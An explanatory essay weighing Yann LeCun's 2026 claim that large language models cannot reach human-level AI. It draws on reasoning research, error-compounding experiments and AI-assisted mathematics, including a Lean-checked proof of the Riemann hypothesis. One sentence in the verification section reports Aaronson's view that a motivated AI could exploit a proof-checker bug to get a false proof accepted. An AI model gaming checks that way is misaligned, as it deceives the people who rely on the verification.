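# Yann LeCun's claim that large language models are a dead end for human-level AI (India AI Impact Summit, February 2026)

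## What LeCun said in New Delhi

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he argued that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will not lead to human-like intelligence, which he thinks is still far off. He had been making this argument since at least 2024, sometimes using the phrase "a dead end", and continued to make it through 2026. In a lecture at Brown University, he said that "literally hundreds of billions" had been invested in an industry that counts on LLMs reaching human level (Brown University, 2026).

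LeCun is best known for the convolutional network, a neural network that sweeps the same small filters across an image. Engineers now use it widely to recognise images and speech. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His speaker biography at ECCV, a computer vision conference, lists him as Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, and now as a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs, the company built on his claim about large language models. Some reporters in Delhi got his job wrong. Deepali (2026), in *LeCun at AI India Impact Summit*, introduced him as Meta's chief AI scientist, although he had left in late 2025 and told the Delhi audience, "I don't work at Meta anymore."

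### Two appearances on two days

The summit was the fourth in a series of global AI summits and ran from 16 to 20 February, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). LeCun spoke at it twice.

On Wednesday 18 February LeCun gave the last keynote at the Research Symposium on AI and Its Impact, a one-day scientific meeting at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre. The Indian government organised it to help turn research into practical results (India-AI Mission, *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and LeCun's fellow laureate Bengio spoke before him. On Thursday 19 February he had a half-hour public conversation with Maria Shakil, managing editor of India Today (transcript in Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation*, 2026).

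Press reports tend to conflate the keynote with the conversation. Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026), published on the Thursday, mentions a keynote without distinguishing it from the conversation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) correctly states both the day and LeCun's new job.

The fullest account of the keynote is DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* (2026). It opens with the same paragraph as the government's notice, Digital India's *India to Champion Edge AI Solutions with Real-World Impact* (2026), so it is probably a reprint of the official press release. According to this account, LeCun said that current systems perform impressively on language and on narrow tasks but "remain far from human-level intelligence". He named four weaknesses: no true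 understanding of the physical world, no persistent memory, weak long-term planning, and safety controls that are not robust enough. He proposed building "world models", systems that predict how a situation will change in response to an action. An AI with a world model could check the consequences of an action before taking it and stay within limits that people set.

Aktagon Signals' *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a machine-written summary of the symposium, matches this account and adds that LeCun compared the amount of public text with what a small child sees. According to the summary, he also proposed JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), a design that learns from video without trying to predict every pixel.

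On Thursday he was more conversational and much kinder to LLMs. He called them "incredibly useful", though he thought they were mostly a way of retrieving information outside a few domains such as writing code. He was bothered that AI systems can pass the bar exam and win mathematics olympiads, yet nobody has a household robot, or a car that can teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice as a 17-year-old does. "We're missing something big still," he said. When Shakil asked whether the smartest mind in history would arrive in our lifetime, LeCun said it might in the lifetime of some people in the room, "possibly not in mine".

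### Where "a dead end" comes from

At least one news digest reported that LeCun called LLMs a dead end in Delhi on 18 February, but the phrase does not appear in DQIndia's account of the keynote or in Aktagon's summary. Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, used it in a subheading about the Thursday conversation, but it is not in the LeCun quotations below that subheading or in Digital Watch's written report of the conversation. The substance of the claim is therefore well attested for 18 February, even though the phrase is not. A YouTube video of the symposium, which Aktagon Signals' *Global South* indicates was the source of the summary, would show his exact words.

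LeCun had used the phrase before, though. In April 2024, The Next Web (2024) quoted him as saying that on the path towards human-level intelligence an LLM is "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end". The phrase also appeared in the press in the month before the summit. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) used it to sum up his interview with the Financial Times, and NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry Is Heading Toward a* (2026) links to a New York Times article of 26 January with "Dead End" in its headline. Journalists may have taken the phrase from this coverage when they reported on his Delhi remarks.

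LeCun had already complained about this. On 8 July 2025, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic asked him on stage whether he still believed LLMs were a dead end. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he replied that this was "a bit of a fake news due to the soundbite habit". He explained that he had called them "a dead end if you are interested in reaching human-level AI", in the sense that they are "not sufficient". He also called them "certainly a useful tool", said that he used them himself, and expected them to keep a role in future systems because they are good at turning thoughts into language. The 2024 quotation supports him on the main point, since it includes the qualification about human-level intelligence in the same sentence.

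It supports him less well on "not sufficient". Calling LLMs an off-ramp is a stronger claim than calling them insufficient, since something insufficient can still be necessary, as an engine is for a car. If LLMs are merely insufficient, a lab may still reach human-level AI by adding the missing parts to one, and the money spent on LLMs will have been useful. If they are a distraction, that spending is slowing the field down. LeCun has also argued for the stronger claim. HEC Paris reported that he told an audience of researchers, students and decision makers, "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs!" Evidence that LLMs lack something supports the weaker claim, but to support his advice he also needs to show that the missing abilities cannot be added to an LLM, or that starting from something else would be quicker.

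### What a language model is, and which parts LeCun rejects

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all of the probability on "Paris". To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

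The weights start out random, and training sets them. Engineers feed the network text written by people and compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token. It is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. In slides for a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) put the training text of an LLM at ten trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

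The network picks up grammar and geography without being taught them, because both help with the guessing. At this stage it only continues text, and may well continue a question with another question, so the labs train it further. People write example answers for it to imitate and rate the answers it produces. The labs then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes the token sequences that scored well more probable. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by checking the final answer or running the code, so the model can practise far beyond the examples people have written. HEC Paris described reinforcement learning as central to OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, both of which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

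This later training matters because a common reply to LeCun is that he is attacking an old kind of system, one that only imitates text. But he has addressed the later training too. In a December 2025 podcast, *EP20* (2025), he listed more training, more synthetic data (training text that AI systems themselves generate), hiring thousands of people to teach the system, and new tweaks to reinforcement learning, and said "It's just never going to work." In the talk that HEC Paris covered, he told researchers to abandon reinforcement learning along with generative models, which produce the data itself, such as words or pixels. His reason there was that "we know it's inefficient". That is a weaker claim than saying it can never work. An inefficient method can still succeed if someone is willing to pay for it, and a number of companies are.

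It is harder to tell what he would count as an LLM. When Thompson pressed him on whether LLMs would never reach human intelligence, LeCun replied that something will, and that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". He may well be right, but the labs keep changing their systems, which now take in images as well as text and use outside tools. If a system developed from today's models reached human level in 2035, LeCun and his opponents could both claim to have been right, he because it was no longer an LLM and they because it had grown out of one.

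His most recent version of the claim is narrower. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese article of 30 November about an interview with him, reports him saying that a system trained only on written data will never reach human-level intelligence. One could accept that and still expect a model trained on text, images and video together to reach it. The label "LLM" therefore won't settle much, and it is more useful to ask of each ability he thinks is missing whether today's systems lack it and whether more training of the same kind could supply it.

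### Human-level AI and the five missing abilities

Most of the industry calls its goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. LeCun dislikes the term because, as he told Shakil, "human intelligence is specialized". He prefers "human-level AI" or "advanced machine intelligence", which gives AMI Labs its name.

In the Thursday conversation, he described intelligence as "an ability to learn new skills extremely quickly" rather than just a collection of skills. He said it even includes managing some tasks at the first attempt without training. By that standard, passing many exams proves little, because the system might have acquired each skill slowly and at great expense. He granted that machines already beat people at a growing number of narrow tasks, and he doubted that anyone could design a single test to show whether people or machines are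 more intelligent. It is therefore hard to use benchmark scores either to refute his position or to prove it.

LeCun's list of what LLMs lack has varied. In July 2025 he named four abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. The official account of the Delhi keynote omits reasoning and adds safety controls. The fifth ability, learning from experience, is clearest in the Thursday conversation. The wording also varies in strength. In 2025 he said that LLMs are not really capable of the four "to the extent that we'd like", while the keynote account calls their long-term planning "weak" and persistent memory "absent". The difference matters because weak abilities might improve as models do, while absent ones suggest that something in the design has to change.

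Most of LeCun's argument starts from the ability to understand the physical world. He told Shakil that babies learn how the world works first by watching it and later by interacting with it. In doing so, they acquire a world model. A child who sees a cup near the edge of a table knows what a push will do without having pushed that cup before. People use such models to handle new situations, and in his view "LLMs don't do this, really".

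He uses "persistent memory" to mean keeping information from one occasion to the next. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can use information from a conversation only if that information is in the text it is currently reading or if software fetches it from an outside store.

LeCun described reasoning to Thompson as a search. A person with a hard problem imagines various scenarios, rejects most of them, and takes longer than they would on an easy one. LeCun objects that an LLM does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. Planning applies the same kind of search to actions. The system predicts where each possible sequence of steps would lead, then chooses the one with the best outcome. Both reasoning and planning depend on the world model, because a system that can't predict the effects of actions can't search through possible outcomes.

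A 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours is learning from experience. The learner already knows from years of experience how objects and people move, so needs only a little practice to learn to drive, and keeps improving after the lessons stop. LeCun pointed out in Delhi that companies have millions of hours of driving data but still have no car that learns this way.

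## Reasoning: how a language model computes an answer

LeCun has two arguments for thinking that LLMs reason badly, both based on the fact that they write one token at a time. The first is that every token gets the same amount of computation. The second is that each token has a small chance of being wrong, so a long enough answer will almost certainly contain a mistake. He made both arguments on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), six months before OpenAI released o1 and long written reasoning became standard, and he has continued to make them since.

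### The same computation for every token

To produce a token, an LLM passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each of which does calculations on the output of the one below. LeCun gave 36 and 92 as example numbers. Because the number is fixed, the amount of computation that goes into an answer depends almost entirely on how many tokens the answer has, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. LeCun called this kind of reasoning "very, very primitive". In the conversation with Thompson that Digital Watch transcribed, he gave the example of asking an LLM to answer yes or no, which gives it one token's worth of computation to decide.

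This is true of a model that has to answer at once, but a model can also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the final answer. If a model with 100 layers writes a 5,000-token chain of thought before answering "yes", it runs through those layers 5,000 times, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes. A model that writes more on harder questions therefore uses more computation on them.

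Chain of thought also changes which problems a model can solve. One example is finding the final order of five cups after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person would work through the list, keeping track of the order. A network that answers at once can do only as many steps in sequence as it has layers, and the list can be far longer. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, can solve only problems in a class called TC0 when it answers at once. These are roughly the problems that a computer with many processors could solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input. Complexity theorists believe that the cup problem is not in TC0.

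With a chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after each instruction, so it only has to work out one rearrangement at a time. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this is enough for problems like the cups if the number of intermediate tokens grows in proportion to the length of the input. If the number can grow as a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as a fixed power of the length. Reviewing this work in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) note that a transformer can in principle carry out any algorithm if there is no limit on the length of the chain or on numerical precision. These theorems only establish that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and the chain might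 have to be impractically long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much difference a chain of thought makes. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then asked them to add up the numbers for a list of words. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, handled over 100. GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet was next with 432. Adding numbers is an easy case, since the additions can in theory happen in parallel, but the gap between six and 2,176 is hard to reconcile with the idea that an LLM does a fixed amount of computation.

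LeCun (2026) discussed chains of thought in *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zürich in June, where he said that the way to get an LLM to reason is to "trick it into generating more tokens". He also said that searching for an answer is "intrinsically more powerful computationally" than going through a fixed number of layers. That is a fair comparison with a model that answers immediately. But search can't compute anything more than a model that can generate unlimited tokens, so for such a model the argument is only about efficiency.

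Writing out more reasoning doesn't always make a model more accurate, either. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on decision points in long tasks, where the right choice depends on how the later work turns out. Both wrote the most reasoning on the questions with the most work still to come, which were also the ones they most often got wrong. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest lowered Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised Luna's by 2.2. The models put more effort into harder questions, as LeCun thinks an intelligent system should, but this did little to help them foresee consequences, which is what he wants a world model to do.

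### Errors that add up

Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent of one another and the model never recovers from one, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With one bad token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct and a 10,000-token answer almost none:

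| Chance of an unrepaired error per token | 1,000 tokens all correct | 10,000 tokens all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 90% |

LeCun put the formula on a slide for a seminar at New York University in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he added on the slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

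The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on three assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists them: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing repairs them. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". The assumption that nothing repairs errors matters most. If the model, or a program that checks its work, catches 99% of errors and redoes those tokens correctly, the rate of unrepaired errors falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the chance of a correct 10,000-token answer rises from 0.005% to about 90%.

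A chain of thought lets a model make such repairs, because it can write down a wrong estimate, detect the error and revise the estimate before giving the final answer. Miranda suggests treating this as a process with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track. If a model leaves the track with probability 0.001 at each token and returns with probability 0.1, then in the long run it is on track 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 99%, of the time, however much it writes. Whether real models behave like this depends on how well they detect their mistakes, and a reliable checker makes detection much easier.

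Errors can also make later errors more likely. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked them to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. This makes sense for a system that has learned to continue text the way it began, since a text full of mistakes probably has more to come. Wrong totals did not have this effect on Qwen3 models trained to reason, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One explanation the researchers offer is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, so it relies less on whatever continuation is most likely.

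Raju and Netrapalli tested LeCun's formula, (1 − e)^n, by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. The formula fitted the results badly. They propose that small inaccuracies in how the model attends to earlier tokens build up with the length c of the task, and that the model makes a mistake when their combined size crosses a threshold. Their own formula uses a noise rate r and the number q of kinds of wrong answer that compete with the right one. When q is 2, it simplifies to an accuracy of 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). Accuracy then stays near 100% for short tasks and falls more gently than LeCun's formula predicts. Once accuracy has dropped to 1%, doubling the length cuts it to about 0.25%, whereas LeCun's formula would give 0.01%. The new formula failed completely on one task but fitted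 most of the others well. LeCun is therefore right that errors accumulate with length, but his formula describes the accumulation poorly for these tasks.

LeCun's formula can also be read optimistically. Sinha and colleagues used it to calculate how long a task a model can complete half the time. The limit is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up on an ordinary test, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

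### Long puzzles

In the best-known experiment on long chains of steps, Apple researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of adjustable difficulty (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The researchers ran 25 attempts at each size on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and a simulator checked every move.

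The reasoning models did better than ordinary LLMs on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both collapsed on harder ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also started using fewer tokens to reason, although they had plenty left. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle barely helped.

The details don't match LeCun's formula, although many people took the results as support for him. If every move carried the same independent risk of error, a model should get about as far into a large puzzle as into a small one. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. It reliably solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed an 11-move puzzle about ferrying people across a river. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger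 river puzzles because these are rare on the web. This fits a different criticism LeCun made to Fridman, that LLMs are reliable on questions like those in their training but not on the enormous range of others.

The experiment also had a serious flaw. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three, and that Apple's team had marked models as failing on those cases. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short to save space. When asked instead for a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

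Shojaee and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper by dropping the impossible river puzzles and noting that the models already failed at three pairs. On the eight-disk tower, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found evidence for both sides. When they removed the length problem by asking for only a few moves at a time, the model still struggled at around eight disks. But it easily solved river puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

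A model that can write the program but can't carry out the moves evidently knows the method but fails to execute it, and in practice it could run the program. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models still collapsed on problems with many dependent steps when they worked without tools, and that letting them write and run code largely prevented this. Apple's team objects that using a tool shows nothing about reasoning, just as a student who integrates with software hasn't shown that they understand calculus. That is reasonable if the question is what the network can do alone. But LeCun's claim is about what can reach human-level AI, and tool use seems relevant to that because people also use computers.

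### A million moves without a mistake

Error correction can let an unreliable model complete a very long task without mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, getting all 1,048,575 required moves right. They told the model the strategy and asked for one move at a time, starting a new conversation for each request and giving only the current position and the previous move. For each move, they kept asking until one answer had come up three more times than any other. They discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

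A small lead in votes is enough to make errors rare. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, waiting for a lead of k votes selects the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion, so the whole puzzle comes out right about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand mistakes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

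This works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where it isn't. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two groups of counters by sliding and jumping. With 12 or more counters on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right but got a few wrong more than half the time, so voting selected the wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model write out the next eight moves whenever the votes disagreed, starting from both the current position and the one before. A wrong move tends to lead to contradictions later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. This raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76% with 13 counters on each side, and GPT-5.2's from 0% to 80% with 17. LeCun wants AI to look ahead before committing to a move, and here an LLM did a simple version of that in text.

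In both experiments the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the work, but most real tasks aren't divided so neatly. On less tidy tasks, recent models' errors still add up. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested six models on command-line tasks divided into successive segments. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%, which compounds to 47% and 16% over six segments. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which has models build working 3D worlds in code, reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on one task fell to about a fifth of its short-task level at 13 steps. The score fell much less when the model worked through a coding tool.

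Long tasks are therefore harder for LLMs, as LeCun says, but his claim that only a major redesign can fix this looks wrong. Checking, voting and learning to reason all leave fewer errors in the final answer, and in 2026 language models wrote long mathematical proofs in which a single uncorrected mistake would have invalidated the proof.

### Thinking without words

LeCun responds to the success of written reasoning by arguing that people reason in their heads. He told Thompson that we don't need to write anything down "unless you do mathematics, which is a special case, or perhaps coding". For example, someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a door pictures it turning and doesn't describe each angle in a sentence. But the exceptions he allows are large, since LLMs have done best in mathematics and coding. Even if he is right about people, a machine might reach the same conclusions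 in a different way.

LeCun has a better case on efficiency. Each pass through an LLM's layers ends in the choice of one token, and the next pass starts from that token. Choosing one token out of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information, while the network's internal representation at that point is a list of thousands of numbers. The next pass can reuse some of the earlier calculations, but the top layers' results reach the bottom layers only through the chosen token, which is a narrow channel for a thought that is hard to put into words.

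LeCun's alternative is to search for an answer among representations. In the design he described to Fridman, a network takes a question and the representation of a possible answer and outputs a single number, which he calls the energy. The energy is zero for a good answer and larger for a bad one. The system starts from a rough answer, calculates which small changes to the representation would lower the energy, makes them and repeats. Harder questions take more rounds. When the energy is low enough, a fairly simple language model turns the result into text. An LLM can also search, by writing many answers and picking the best, but LeCun calls this "horribly inefficient" because the model has to write out every candidate in full. Words are separate units, so the system can't improve a sentence through tiny adjustments, as it can with the list of numbers that makes up a representation. In a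 published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how a system that can predict a chemical compound's properties could search for changes that would give the compound a desired property.

A good energy function is hard to get. The search looks for the answer with the lowest energy, so if the network wrongly gives a bad answer a low energy, a longer search is more likely to find it. Search also doesn't stop errors from accumulating. A world model that predicts ten steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next, so its mistakes can build up much as an LLM's do.

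Some researchers have been moving LLMs in this direction. In a paper first posted in December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego described Coconut, a system that feeds the network's last internal representation back in as the next input without turning it into a token. It scored 97% on a test of logical planning, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning, but only 34% on school mathematics, compared with 43%. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the results are weak evidence about full-size models. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that can run the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. This removes the fixed amount of computation per token that LeCun objects to, and the model's answers improved with more repetitions. The same year, Alexi Gladstone and colleagues built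 transformers that find each prediction by lowering an energy, much as he proposes, though again only in small models.

Geiping's model is still an LLM by the usual definition, because it learns by predicting the next token of text and produces its answers token by token. Coconut starts from an ordinary language model and changes only how it does its intermediate reasoning. Gladstone's model is harder to classify, because it trains on text like an LLM but computes its predictions by search. If designs like these work at scale, LeCun will have been right that thinking in tokens was a limitation. But the labs will have removed that limitation by modifying language models, which is hard to reconcile with his advice not to work on them.

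## What language models have done in mathematics, code and research

In his conversation with Maria Shakil on 19 February, LeCun called LLMs "mostly information retrieval systems". In his view, they compress facts people have already written down and make them easy to access, as a natural successor to the printing press, the library and the search engine. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said LLMs give "the impression" of going beyond retrieval in writing code and "maybe doing some type of mathematics". But he added that reasoning in these domains is largely symbol manipulation. He thinks this suits LLMs because there are only finitely many symbols, whereas the physical world is continuous and messy.

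An LLM that only retrieved information could answer a question if someone had already published the answer, or something close to it, but it would fail on problems that nobody had solved. This is hard to test because retrieval can look like discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, pointed out that the model had found existing papers he didn't know about. Famous open problems make a better test because many experts have worked on them and are unlikely to have missed a published solution.

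LeCun might mean retrieval in a looser sense, where the model finds pieces of known work and combines them in a new way. But human mathematicians do this too, so retrieval in that sense wouldn't be much of a limitation.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Until November 2026, the most famous open problem in mathematics was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, about one whole number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln(x) for every whole number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes. The actual number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts to, which is 1,000 in this example. The exact hypothesis is that the zeta function, which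 encodes the primes, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points with real part 1/2.

Anthropic had already asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In August, it reported that Claude had failed but had found a new result about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but said that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), AI had shown by October that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line where Riemann expected them. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance was less than 1/2.

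On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with an unreleased version of Claude. Alpöge is a number theorist and junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a larger family of functions.

Alpöge described who did what in a four-page note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge set the direction by trying to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. "And then Claude began to leave me in awe," he wrote. Near the end, he said, Claude "far outpaced" him.

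He gave one example of Claude's contribution. Mathematicians proved long ago that a version of the hypothesis holds for function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler argument, which constructs a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of the points one wants to count. A polynomial of degree 100 that is zero ten times over at each point can have at most ten such points, so the construction limits how many there are. But repeated zeros are defined using derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge and Claude looked at theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and linked them in a chain so that each lift took the place of one repeated zero. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.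 Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

According to the note, the advances that led to the proof took place from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge and Claude had been working together for some months by then.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge didn't publish a paper. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms and from earlier steps. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently listed four things to check before believing such a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after Alpöge's announcement, certifies that this one meets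 all four:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

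The fourth check matters because kernels can have bugs. Aaronson points out that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a flaw. In this case the same false step would have to get past several separate programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument. Sutherland (2026) published the files in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* so that others could repeat the checks. One independent checker went through the whole proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Because programs check the proof, people only need to read the statement of the hypothesis, which is a couple of lines long.

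Nobody can yet explain in ordinary mathematical language why the proof works. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and put the real length at about 60,000. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," Alpöge added. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to distil the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to understand and share a proof, so that they don't have to take anyone's word for the result.

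That is reasonable to want from mathematics, but it has little bearing on whether Claude retrieved the proof. Claude could only have retrieved a proof that someone had already written. The nearest candidate is a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which takes a different approach. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the draft appeared on the same day as Alpöge's announcement, and Masullo himself says it is far from ready. Claude certainly drew on existing knowledge. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Knowing that number theory is retrieval in LeCun's sense, but many number theorists know much of it too, and none of them had proved the hypothesis with it.

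### OpenAI's October results and a test in physics

The Riemann proof involved an expert, so on its own it can't show what a model does without one. OpenAI's results from the month before are better evidence of that. On 6 October, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on more than 370 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which would be an astonishing rate for a human mathematician working on open problems.

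OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Aaronson notes that, as of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been wrong. Here Lean, a proof checker, catches the kind of mistake LeCun expects to accumulate in long answers.

Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, two other central conjectures in analysis. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, is about how little space is needed to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the models found the proof on 18 October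 and that a Lean version existed the next day. A month earlier, as De Toffoli and Duede recount, OpenAI had released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, which set off a dispute about how much credit people deserved.

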